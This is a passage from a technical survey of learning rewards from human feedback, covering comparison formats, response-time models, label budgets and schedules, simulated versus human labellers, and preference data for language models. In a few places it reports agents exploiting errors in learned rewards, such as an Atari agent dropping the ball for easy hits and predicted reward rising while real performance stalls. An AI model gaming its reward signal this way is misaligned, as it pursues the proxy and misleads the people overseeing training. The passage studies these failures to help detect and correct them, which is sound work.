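The researchers tested the method on six tasks with a simulated teacher that made random errors. A version that chose groups from across the range of quality scored 69% higher than separate pairs on a standardised scale, but it also used more pairs, an average of 690 instead of 400. When every method had the same number of pairs, groups chosen automatically by disagreement did worse than separate pairs, which suggests that the automatic version had benefited from having more pairs rather than better ones.

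The researchers also timed themselves using the software. They taught Hopper a double backflip with 1,032 pairs in 34 minutes, or about 30 pairs per minute. Teaching a two-legged robot to do the splits took 616 pairs and 40 minutes (about 15 per minute), and teaching Half-Cheetah to stand up took 601 pairs and 35 minutes (about 17 per minute). The last two rates are within the range of the contractors in 2017, who gave 12 to 20 separate answers per minute. In a separate evaluation with experts, groups produced 86.7% more pairs than ordinary comparisons, but pairs from the same group judgement teach less than the same number of separate answers.

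The user's freedom to choose may be more valuable than the extra pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. If people only say that standing is better than lying down, it learns to stand still. Someone who can see all the recorded behaviour can look for a clip of the robot crawling and mark it as better than lying still.

### Saying what should change

A preference for one clip over another doesn't show whether the person liked its speed, smoothness or path. A remark such as "move more slowly near the cup" identifies the reason, and the person needs to see only one clip to make it. If behaviour can vary in ten ways, and a person can ask for more or less of each, choosing one of the 20 possible remarks can convey up to 4.3 bits.

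Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) used such remarks to teach robots in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. They trained a network to represent movements and sentences in the same space, so that "more slowly" corresponds to a direction from one movement to another. The algorithm then looks for a reward that increases in the directions people ask for. In their human study, the method was 11.3% more time-efficient than learning from comparisons, and people rated the resulting behaviour 23.9% higher. The gain in time is modest, perhaps because thinking of a remark takes longer than pressing a key.

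Giving a general instruction can take even less human effort. In the house-search study, the researchers had ChatGPT weight the five goals based on one written instruction per scenario. People judged the resulting behaviour suitable 60% of the time, more often than they did the behaviour learned from 50 ordinary comparisons. But the robot had already learned to pursue each goal, and the goals had names. Language helps less when people can recognise a movement but not describe it.

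### Asking how strong a preference is

A simpler addition is to ask whether the preferred clip is slightly or clearly better. This gives four possible answers, or up to 2 bits instead of 1. The algorithm can use the extra detail by changing $\mu$, the target probability in the comparison loss that the person prefers the first clip. For example, the designer might set $\mu$ to 0.7 when the first clip is slightly better and 0.95 when it is clearly better. The loss is then smallest when the first clip's predicted return is higher by 0.85 in the first case and 2.94 in the second.

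The designer has to guess these targets, and people may disagree about what counts as "clearly". Asking people how strongly they prefer a clip therefore brings back some of the scale problems that comparisons avoid. The extra choice also takes time. If it adds half a second to a 4-second comparison, each answer has to be at least 12.5% more informative to be worth it.

### What hesitation reveals

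Response time may reveal the strength of a preference without a second question, because people usually decide quickly when one option is much better. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology, explains this as an accumulation of evidence. The evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in value, $u$, with random noise added. The person answers when the evidence reaches a barrier at $a$ for one option or $-a$ for the other.

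Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used a version of this model in which the chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a different scale. When the options are equal, the average decision time is $a^2$. A cautious person has a higher barrier, so they take longer and make fewer mistakes. The total response time also includes the time to take in the options.

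The table uses $a = 2$. The last two columns give the Fisher information about $u$ in one answer, assuming the barrier is known. It is $a^2[1-\tanh^2(au)]$ for the choice alone and $\mathbb{E}[t]$ for the choice and the decision time together.

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time | Information from the choice | Information from choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
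| 0 | 50% | 4.0 s | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 3.7 s | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.0 s | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 98% | 1.9 s | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 1.0 s | 0.005 | 1.0 |

People almost always choose the better option in the last two rows, so it is hard to tell a difference of 1 from a difference of 2 by their choices alone. But their decision times differ by almost a factor of two between those rows. For near ties, however, recording the time adds almost nothing.

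Li and colleagues estimate $u/a$ by dividing the average choice, with each choice counted as 1 or −1, by the average decision time. If someone chooses the option counted as 1 all 20 times, the estimate is 1 when they take 1 second on average and 0.5 when they take 2 seconds, a difference the choices alone would not show.

Li and colleagues tested the estimate using three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and used it to simulate new answers. The algorithm had a fixed amount of simulated answering time to find each simulated person's favourite option. It made fewer errors in the same time when it used decision times. Favouring questions with nearly equal options worked less well than spreading the questions more evenly, partly because those questions took longest to answer.

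### Estimating the average time

Reward models usually learn from thousands of different pairs, each judged once, so there is no average time for any particular pair. An algorithm can predict the average from similar pairs, but errors in this prediction distort the reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that is much less sensitive to them. With the barrier at 1, it is:

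$$L=\left(y-(T-\hat t)\,\tilde u-\hat t\,\hat u\right)^2$$

Here $y$ is the choice (1 or −1), $T$ is the recorded decision time and $\hat t$ is the predicted average time. The algorithm first makes a rough estimate $\tilde u$ of the difference in value, for example from the choices alone, and then finds the final estimate $\hat u$ that minimises the loss. The middle term corrects for the gap between the recorded and predicted times.

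Suppose the true difference in value is 1. The average choice and the average decision time are then both 0.76. If the algorithm predicts an average time of 0.90, dividing the average choice by the predicted time gives $0.76/0.90$, or 0.85, which is 15% too low. With the same predicted time and a rough first estimate of 0.8 for the difference, the new loss gives 0.97. The remaining error is small because it is proportional to the product of the errors in the predicted time and the first estimate.

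Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error from learning from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows much more slowly. The method also learned more accurate rewards from the same number of answers in experiments with neural networks and with pairs of AI-generated images. However, they simulated every response time with the drift-diffusion model. The images came from a real dataset, but the choices between them were also simulated. The experiments therefore show how much the method gains when people behave as the model assumes.

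### Using only the order of the times

Real response times also depend on the person, the task and interruptions. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, not their values. It groups comparisons that should be similar, such as all those from one person, and ranks them within each group from the fastest answer to the slowest. It assumes only that faster answers in the same group tend to mean stronger preferences.

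The reward model then learns to predict a larger difference in return for the faster answers. Suppose a person makes one comparison quickly and another slowly, and the model predicts that their chosen clips are better by 2 and by 1. The method adds a dummy comparison with a difference of zero at the bottom of the ranking and calculates the probability of the whole order:

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0}\approx 0.49$$

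If the model had predicted 1 for the fast answer and 2 for the slow one, the probability would be 0.22 and the loss would be higher. The dummy comparison makes the model put the chosen clip ahead in every pair. When a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so answers without a usable time can still be included.

On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as many comparisons as the ordinary model to perform equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues found that real response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared texts written by language models. The recorded times included much more than the decision, because people also stated the strength of their preferences, judged several qualities and gave reasons.

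They used the same dataset to test stated strength of preference. Ranking "clear" preferences above "slight" ones raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. Four people had judged each pair, and ranking the pairs by how much those people agreed raised accuracy by 3 points. Ranking by agreement matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs, but this saves human time only if several people would have judged every pair anyway.

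They also trained agents on three simulated robots and a driving task, using true differences in return as the measure of preference strength. The agents generally improved, but often by less than the uncertainty in the results. So there is good evidence that knowing the strength of preferences helps a reward model, but not yet good evidence that response times measure it well enough when people judge agents.

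Response times are harder to interpret for video. If a robot falls 1.2 seconds into a clip, even a confident viewer can't react sooner, so the answer may look hesitant. It is better to measure the time from the end of the clip and prevent people from answering before then. The software should also record replays and pauses. Any questions about how strong the preference is or the reasons for it should appear on a separate screen after the choice.

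## How many labels to collect, and when

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human comparisons per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. Later studies have used between 50 and 50,000. The studies with the most labels used simulated teachers, which require no human effort to answer, and those with the fewest started the agent with recordings of competent behaviour. A label count therefore means little without these details. How much an agent learns from a given number of labels also depends heavily on when people give them.

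### Label counts since 2017

In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents with four budgets: 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. They assumed that a person gives 750 labels an hour, so the largest budget would take about nine hours and the smallest an hour and a half. A simulated teacher gave most of the answers. When the agents had no demonstrations to start from, doubling the budget made surprisingly little difference:

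| Game | Score with 3,400 labels | Score with 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 |

The drops in Beam Rider and Q*bert may be due to chance, since each score is an average of only three runs. In two harder games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress. They almost never scored a point, so most pairs of clips were ties.

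Label counts rose with robot-arm tasks. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced two ways to get more out of each label, but it also took on harder tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) puts PEBBLE's budget at 25,000 answers for opening a drawer and up to 50,000 for some other arm tasks. At 750 answers an hour, a person would need about 33 hours to provide the labels for the drawer task.

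Park, Seo and colleagues extended PEBBLE in 2022 with SURF, a method that adds labels without asking people for more. When the reward model is confident in its prediction for a pair of clips that no one has judged, SURF uses that prediction as the label. It also trims the labelled clips in different ways to make extra training examples. Ibarz's group had tried to learn from unlabelled clips on Atari four years earlier, without much improvement.

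Studies with real people use far fewer labels. In 2025 Cao and colleagues used 400 comparisons, after giving each of their five volunteers a short practice round. Taranovic and colleagues had ten people compare clips of a robot arm pressing a button and opening a door. Each person made 50 comparisons per task, for a total of 500 per task, but each agent learned from only one person's 50.

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning and collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games.

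| Study | Comparisons per agent | Time at 750 an hour | Who answered | What the agent started with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | 1,133 to 6,800 | 1.5 to 9 hours | Mostly a simulated teacher | Nothing, or demonstrations |
| Lee and colleagues | 25,000 (drawer) | 33 hours | Simulated teacher | Its own exploration |
| Hejna and Sadigh | About 1,250 (drawer) | 1.7 hours | Simulated teacher | A reward model trained on ten other tasks |
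| Yuan and colleagues | 2,000 (Atari) | 2.7 hours | Crowd workers | Recorded play |
| Cao and colleagues | 400 | 32 minutes | Five volunteers | A rough hand-written reward |
| Taranovic and colleagues | 50 | 4 minutes | One person | Recorded runs of mixed quality |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show a clear trend. But every study that managed with 2,000 labels or fewer on a difficult task gave the agent something besides the labels to learn from.

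### What brought the numbers down

Reusing old experience reduces how much new experience an agent needs. The algorithms in the 2017 experiments learned from the agent's latest behaviour and then discarded it. PEBBLE uses an algorithm that stores past steps and keeps learning from them. The stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes, so Lee and colleagues recalculate the reward of every stored step after each update. Suppose the agent once touched the drawer handle by accident, and the reward model, which had not yet learned anything about handles, gave that step 0.1. After people prefer some clips of the arm near the handle, the same step might get 0.8, and the agent can learn from it without touching the handle again. Ibarz's agents did much the same in 2018 by storing steps without rewards and computing the rewards when needed.

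PEBBLE's other improvement is to explore before the first question. An untrained robot twitches at random, so early clips look alike and people can hardly judge them. Lee and colleagues first train the agent without any human feedback, on a reward for being somewhere unusual:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th closest state among those the agent has already visited. The reward is 0.69 if that neighbour is 2 units away and −2.3 if it is 0.1 units away. By the time people see the first clips, the robot has tried many different movements.

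Hejna and Sadigh replaced this exploration phase with training on related tasks. Someone who has taught an arm to open windows and drawers has already taught it much of what matters for a door. Their method searches for a starting point $\psi$ for the reward model that minimises

$$\sum_{i}L\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big)$$

where $D_i$ is the set of comparisons from earlier task $i$, $L$ is the comparison loss and $\alpha$ is the size of a training step. The expression inside the outer $L$ is the reward model after one step of training on task $i$. The method therefore looks for a model that fits any of the earlier tasks after very little training, in the hope that it will adapt to a new one just as quickly. With ten earlier tasks, it generally matched PEBBLE's results with a twentieth of the labels, and on three tasks half of that was nearly as good.

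However, a program labelled the earlier tasks using their true rewards. If people had to supply those labels, the method would save time only over a series of new tasks. Pretraining on earlier tasks can also hinder learning a new one. When people taught a robot arm to close a door, PEBBLE made decent progress by slamming the arm into the door, while the pretrained reward model rewarded grasping the handle first.

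Demonstrations are the most direct help if someone can perform the task. In Q*bert, Ibarz and colleagues got better results from demonstrations and 1,133 labels than from 6,800 labels alone. The demonstrations last about 84 minutes and the 1,133 labels would take 91, so the combination takes just under three hours of human time instead of nine. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single playthrough, helped significantly.

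They also used the demonstrations to produce labels automatically. The software paired each clip from the first batch with a random clip of the expert and recorded the expert's as better, which added 1,000 labels to the 500 from humans. This helped in games where rewards are hard to find, but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had never used the best strategy. In Enduro, the agents played better than the expert, and the demonstrations held them back.

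### Labels and environment steps in theory

An agent may take millions of steps in its environment. If the number of labels had to grow in proportion, no budget would be large enough. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that it doesn't have to. Their method connects an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to the people who answer:

1. It keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the answers so far.
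2. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new run, the method checks how much better each function rates that run than a fixed reference run.
3. If the functions nearly agree, it passes on their prediction and asks nobody.
4. If they disagree, people compare the two runs many times. The method estimates the difference in reward from the share of answers for each run, then removes the functions that don't fit.

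Their Theorem 4 guarantees a nearly optimal policy in as many steps as the same algorithm would need with the true reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

Here $d_R$ measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, which is roughly how many runs people have to judge before the rewards of all other runs can be worked out. The symbol $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preferences, and $g$ is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate. The number of steps does not appear in the formula.

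The number of labels needed can still be large. If the reward is a weighted sum of a handful of features, $d_R$ is about the number of features, but if every combination of state and action has its own unrelated reward, $d_R$ is the number of combinations. In the second case, for a task with 100 states, 4 actions and runs of 20 steps, the guaranteed limit on questions is at least 320 times the limit on runs. The proof also assumes that repeated answers about the same pair are independent, whereas a person would probably remember the previous answer.

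Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two costs completely. Their agent explores without feedback and collects pairs of runs that differ in every feature the reward might depend on. People then compare all the pairs in one batch. For a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the number of answers needed is proportional to

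$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the agent's average return may fall short of the best, and $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the highest possible return of a run. A larger world requires more exploration but no more answers. Halving the acceptable shortfall, on the other hand, takes four times as many answers, which is one reason why extra labels bring diminishing returns.

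Collecting every label before training failed in the 2017 experiments. This is compatible with the proof, which assumes that the features are known and that exploration has covered all of them before people give any labels. A reward model that learns from images doesn't start with a list of features, and an untrained Pong player will not produce a long rally however many clips people watch.

### A schedule that starts dense and thins out

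In practice, then, the labels have to follow the agent into new behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 labels before training and then asked for more at a rate roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5}{T+5}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps so far in millions. For a total of 6,800 labels over 50 million steps, this works out as follows:

| Steps so far | Labels per million steps | Labels so far |
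|---|---|---|
| 0 | 526 | 500 |
| 5 million | 263 | 2,320 |
| 10 million | 175 | 3,390 |
| 25 million | 88 | 5,210 |
| 50 million | 48 | 6,800 |

Half of the labels arrive in the first fifth of the run, when the agent's behaviour changes fastest and the reward model has had the least training. Another 23% arrive in the second half, which lets people catch late exploits of the reward model.

The human labellers worked in batches about six hours apart, and the agent took 1.2 million steps between batches. On this schedule, the first batch contains about 565 comparisons, which take 45 minutes, and the last contains 58, which take less than 5 minutes. The agent could exploit an error for up to six hours before anyone noticed. With shorter gaps, people would catch errors sooner but would have to be available more often.

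### Labelling recorded behaviour

Timing matters much less when the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. People can then answer all the questions in one batch, because the training algorithm keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. The agent therefore has little chance of reaching situations that the reward model was not trained on.

The recordings have to include good behaviour, however. Those used by Taranovic and colleagues came in equal parts from four policies of different quality, and on most tasks the best one succeeded more than 90% of the time. With simulated answers, the average success rates on ten robot-arm tasks were:

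| | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 46% | 57% |
| PAWS | 51% | 78% |

Fifty comparisons added only 5 percentage points to what the agent could learn by imitation, while 500 added 21. Part of the improvement from 50 to 500 comparisons came from having more footage, since imitation also improved.

The number of labels also affects how selective the agent should be. PAWS gives most weight to the clips it rates best. With 500 comparisons on three of the tasks, it worked best when the weights were equivalent to using about 10% of the data. With 50 comparisons, a much larger share worked better. A tenth of 50 comparisons is only five, which is too few to learn a movement from.

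With a fixed dataset, an agent can't learn a behaviour that nobody recorded, such as a backflip, and people can't ask to see what the agent would do next. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) uses existing comparisons to form a first estimate of the reward and of how the environment works, then collects feedback on new runs that should help identify the best policy. A team with old labels from a similar project could save part of its budget this way.

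### How simulated teachers differ from people

Most of the label counts above come from simulated teachers that never make a mistake. *B-Pref* (2021) introduced a set of imperfect ones for more realistic tests. Each changes the perfect teacher's answers in a different way:

| Error | What the simulated teacher does |
|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | Gives less weight to a reward the earlier it comes in the clip |
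| Random choice | Picks the better clip only with a certain probability, which is higher when the gap is larger |
| Mistakes | Reverses a fixed share of its answers |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer when both clips have low returns |
| Ties | Calls two clips equal when their returns are close |

Short-sightedness means that a reward $t$ steps before the end counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one at the end. With $\gamma=0.9$, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight, so a robot that runs well and then stumbles is judged poorly. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy answers, uses the same definitions.

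All these teachers still know the true reward, and most of their errors average out over many answers, but people's errors often don't. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers who worked for Ibarz and colleagues cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which didn't lower the score, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which left it repeating useless movements. More labels from the same people would have reinforced these behaviours. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were plain mistakes, and simulated mistakes at that rate did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge.

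Direct measurements of the gap between simulated and human answers give mixed results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained on each kind of answer about recorded behaviour. The average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human ones. The entire difference comes from two datasets of a walking robot, where scores fell from 108.1 to 90.8 and from 66.3 to 59.4. On the other five datasets, the average was about the same with simulated answers (75.2) as with human ones (75.6).

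Yuan and colleagues found the opposite on Atari, where agents trained on crowd workers' answers scored higher in all five games. The difference was tiny in three games but large in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Q*bert (11,302 against 8,171). Yuan and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip with the whole game in mind, while the simulated teacher only adds up the rewards inside it. On walking and running robots, the gap depended on the algorithm that trained the agent. With one algorithm, average scores were 73.3 for crowd answers and 73.7 for simulated ones. With another, the same answers gave 51.9 and 74.8.

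The crowd answers were unusually accurate because the workers saw five examples with explanations and the researchers discarded answers from people who did badly on questions with known answers. In a test on a driving task, these steps raised agreement with experts to 98%. Screening is clearly worth copying, but the discarded answers took time, and the counts above don't reflect that.

The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns, but agents trained on their ratings did almost as well as agents trained on simulated ratings.

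The human results for PAWS show that such comparisons are easy to misread. With 50 human answers instead of 50 simulated ones, its success rate fell from 82% to 56% on the button and rose from 65% to 86% on the door. But the success rate of plain imitation also fell on the button, from 69% to 45%, and rose on the door, from 48% to 74%. Differences between the two samples of clips therefore probably explain much of the change.

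A sensible planning rule is to double any label count that comes from a perfect simulated teacher. Twofold was the largest difference between real and simulated teachers on most robot tasks in 2017, though doubling won't correct for people who teach the wrong thing. Tests with real people remain uncommon. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) study how to serve up to 100 users with different tastes, but they simulate all of them, some with *B-Pref*'s errors, and leave real users to future work.

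### A plan for five hours of labelling

How many answers five hours will buy depends on the format and on the people:

| Format and speed | Answers in five hours |
|---|---|
| Comparisons at 3 seconds each | 6,000 |
| Comparisons at 5 seconds each | 3,600 |
| Comparisons at 8.7 a minute | About 2,600 |
| Good-or-bad ratings at 14 a minute | About 4,200 |

The first two speeds are those of the 2017 contractors, and the last two come from the half-hour sessions in White's study. It is safer to plan with the slower figure for comparisons and treat anything beyond it as a bonus. The time could be divided like this:

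| Purpose | Minutes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 30 | 260 |
| First batch, before training | 45 | 390 |
| Five sessions during training | 135 | 1,175 |
| Held-out test pairs | 30 | 260 |
| Repeated pairs | 15 | 130 |
| Late reserve | 45 | Up to 390 |

A half-hour pilot is enough to time both formats and two or three clip lengths, but not to train a separate reward model on each. If the pilot clips come from the same task, their labels can go into the training data.

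Before the first batch of labels, the agent should explore on its own, as in PEBBLE, so that the clips show more than random twitching. If someone can demonstrate the task, they could give 20 minutes of demonstrations in the time it takes to make 174 comparisons. That is probably a good use of the time if the agent would rarely succeed by chance.

During training, people find it easier to label in blocks than to answer a slowly falling number of questions. Equal sessions with growing gaps between them have the same effect as gradually lowering the labeling rate. If that rate halves over the first tenth of training, as it did for Ibarz's agents, five 27-minute sessions belong at about 3%, 11%, 23%, 44% and 77% of the run.

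**Held-out test pairs** measure how often the reward model predicts an answer it hasn't learned from. With 260 pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The pairs should come from every session, because a model can be accurate on early clips and wrong about the latest ones. Ibarz and colleagues set aside 37% of their labels to keep the reward model from overfitting. Doing the same on this budget would take 960 comparisons, so a smaller set that only measures accuracy seems a better use of the time.

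People label some earlier pairs again, with left and right swapped, to measure how often they agree with themselves. If self-agreement is about 85%, 65 repeats in each half of the project can reliably detect a drop of about 12 percentage points, but not a smaller one.

About 15 minutes of the late reserve can go to clips from the final stage, and 30 to whole runs. If each run lasts a minute and the viewer watches the two runs in a pair one after the other, half an hour is enough for 14 comparisons. Each comparison should set the current agent against an earlier version, without telling the viewer which is which. If the two were equally good, the current one would win 11 or more of the 14 only about 3% of the time.

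For ratings, the same shares give about 420 answers for the pilot and 1,900 for the five sessions. Some of the repeated ratings need to be of clips from the start of the project, because people's standards may have changed since then.

### Signs of trouble

Self-agreement on new pairs will fall late in training even if nothing is wrong, because late clips resemble each other more. Experimenters can check for a real problem by showing people old pairs again. If people become inconsistent on those too, they are probably tired and need a break or shorter sessions. If they consistently reverse a certain kind of answer, the experimenters should settle the instructions and discard or repeat the labels that no longer apply.

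*People skip more pairs.* When Hejna and Sadigh worked with real users, selection by disagreement often produced pairs that looked identical. The researchers added a skip button and mixed in more random pairs. They also let the agent train for longer between sessions, so that people would have more of its current behaviour to judge. If people skip random pairs as well, the problem is probably the clips.

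*Predicted reward climbs while people see no improvement.* This is the most serious sign, because the agent has probably found an error in the reward model. Training should pause while people compare the newest clips with older ones, so that the behaviour exploiting the error gets low marks. The late reserve of labels is meant for these comparisons, and can go back into ordinary sessions if the problem never appears. Brief episodes are normal. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily while predicted reward rose, even with regular feedback, and especially when the labels contained mistakes. If the behaviour persists after one more session, it is better to return to an earlier version of the agent and continue training it with the corrected reward model.

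*Held-out accuracy is high but the agent doesn't learn.* More labels will not help here. Kim and Choi trained reward models until they predicted at least 90% of held-out answers correctly, but some still failed to train a simulated Half-Cheetah to run at the speed a user wanted. For the fastest target, the user's satisfaction stayed at 0.001 out of 1 even when the agent trained eight times as long. Starting from an agent that had already learned to satisfy a less demanding user worked much better and needed no more labels.

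## Language models as the agent taught and as the judge

Developers also use human feedback to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and its action is the next token. A sentence or a step of reasoning corresponds to a clip. A whole run is a complete answer, or all the work on a long task such as repairing a program.

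### Why people compare whole answers

People rarely judge single tokens, which often mean nothing on their own. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives "Brit", "ce" and "cod" as examples from one model's vocabulary. Most datasets instead contain comparisons of two complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers start from the same state, as Wilson and colleagues required of their clips, and both run to the end, so people don't have to guess how either would have continued.

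The shared prompt matters because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) analysed answers to 5,000 prompts and found that differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in quality scores. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes these differences. The comparison doesn't show how good the answers to a prompt are on average, but this does no harm, because a language model doesn't choose its prompts and only has to find the best answer to each.

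Raters spend most of their time reading. Suppose a prompt and its source document take 3 minutes to read, each answer takes 1 minute and each decision takes 30 seconds. Comparing two answers then takes 5.5 minutes and scoring one takes 4.5, a ratio of 1.22. This slightly favours comparisons, because the break-even ratio for similar items is 1.27. With a one-line prompt, a comparison takes 2.5 minutes and a score takes 1.5, and the ratio of 1.67 favours scores.

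But someone who has read both answers can also score both. In the first case, this takes 6 minutes instead of 5.5 and would give about 57% more information about the gap between the answers if scores and comparisons were equally noisy. So for long texts, the main decision is what to ask someone after they have read the answers.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), comparing answers to different prompts trained better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. But another reward model supplied those labels. A person would have to read two prompts for every pair and compare answers to different tasks, such as a recipe and a proof.

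### Scores and comparisons of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same answers in pairs. The scores and the comparison disagreed for 58% of 500 pairs. Ties and noise probably explain much of this. Two answers that both score 5 count as a disagreement if the person comparing them prefers one, and one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time. People also seemed to use different standards for the two tasks, giving higher scores to answers packed with information but choosing the more accurate answer in a comparison.

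The feedback format used for testing also affected the results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference, the model trained on comparisons led the untrained one by 11.2 percentage points, and the model trained on scores led by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the leads were 4 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the model trained on scores. A study that tests both models only with comparisons may therefore favour the one trained on comparisons.

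A better-matched experiment came a year later. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people read each pair of answers, score both for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then say which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models on about 6,800 pairs and tested how often each model picked the better answer on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test pairs:

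| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Scores first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The weighted version multiplies the usual comparison loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strong the preference was. Scores and weighted comparisons did equally well, since the 0.3-point difference between them could easily be chance on a test of this size. Comparisons still captured differences that a five-point scale rounds away, because people consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

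The experiment can't show how well scores would have worked if people had scored each answer separately, because everyone saw both answers while scoring them. Wang and colleagues also dropped the pairs on which people disagreed or had no overall preference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.49 in the raw comparisons to 0.88 in those they kept.

The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), covers preferences across diverse tasks and languages. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), on AI assistants that handle personal information, combines the two formats differently. Each person compares two answers, marks whether each one leaks something sensitive or omits something the task needs, and describes the problem. The marks can show that both answers are bad.

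### Trade-offs between prompts

Comparisons discard each prompt's average score, which is harmless, but they also discard the size of an improvement. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this can lead to choosing the wrong model. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, while model B words two other answers slightly better. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the correction is worth 100 and each rewording 0.2, A is better by 99.6 in total.

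They prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem using only comparisons of answers to the same prompt. Suppose one model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another. Two developers can agree on both comparisons but disagree about which prompt matters more. They then supply identical data but want different models, so any algorithm gives one of them the wrong model.

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose each answer, but that frequency can be the same for small and large improvements. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone prefers an answer once a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice has been removed, although removing the advice matters far more. Datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often people would choose each answer.

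The proof doesn't cover some kinds of comparison, such as judging which of two corrections matters more or comparing two models over several prompts at once. A person's answer to either would help settle the trade-off.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people for the most they would pay to get the better answer in place of the worse one. Money provides a scale on which 5 is five times as much as 1, which a rating from 1 to 5 does not. If a person would pay $w$ to replace answer $y$ with answer $y'$ to prompt $x$, the reward model minimises

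$$L=\sum\left(\hat r(x,y')-\hat r(x,y)-w\right)^2$$

As in a comparison, a change in how generously someone judges cancels out, but a change in how freely they spend does not.

Five people, paid about $15 an hour, gave more than 25,000 such judgements. They reported that naming an amount made each judgement 6% to 10% slower, though they did not have to pay the amounts they named. On a small set that several people judged, they agreed about 67% of the time.

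The researchers then compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version that learns from the amounts. In one experiment, people judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The version with amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising.

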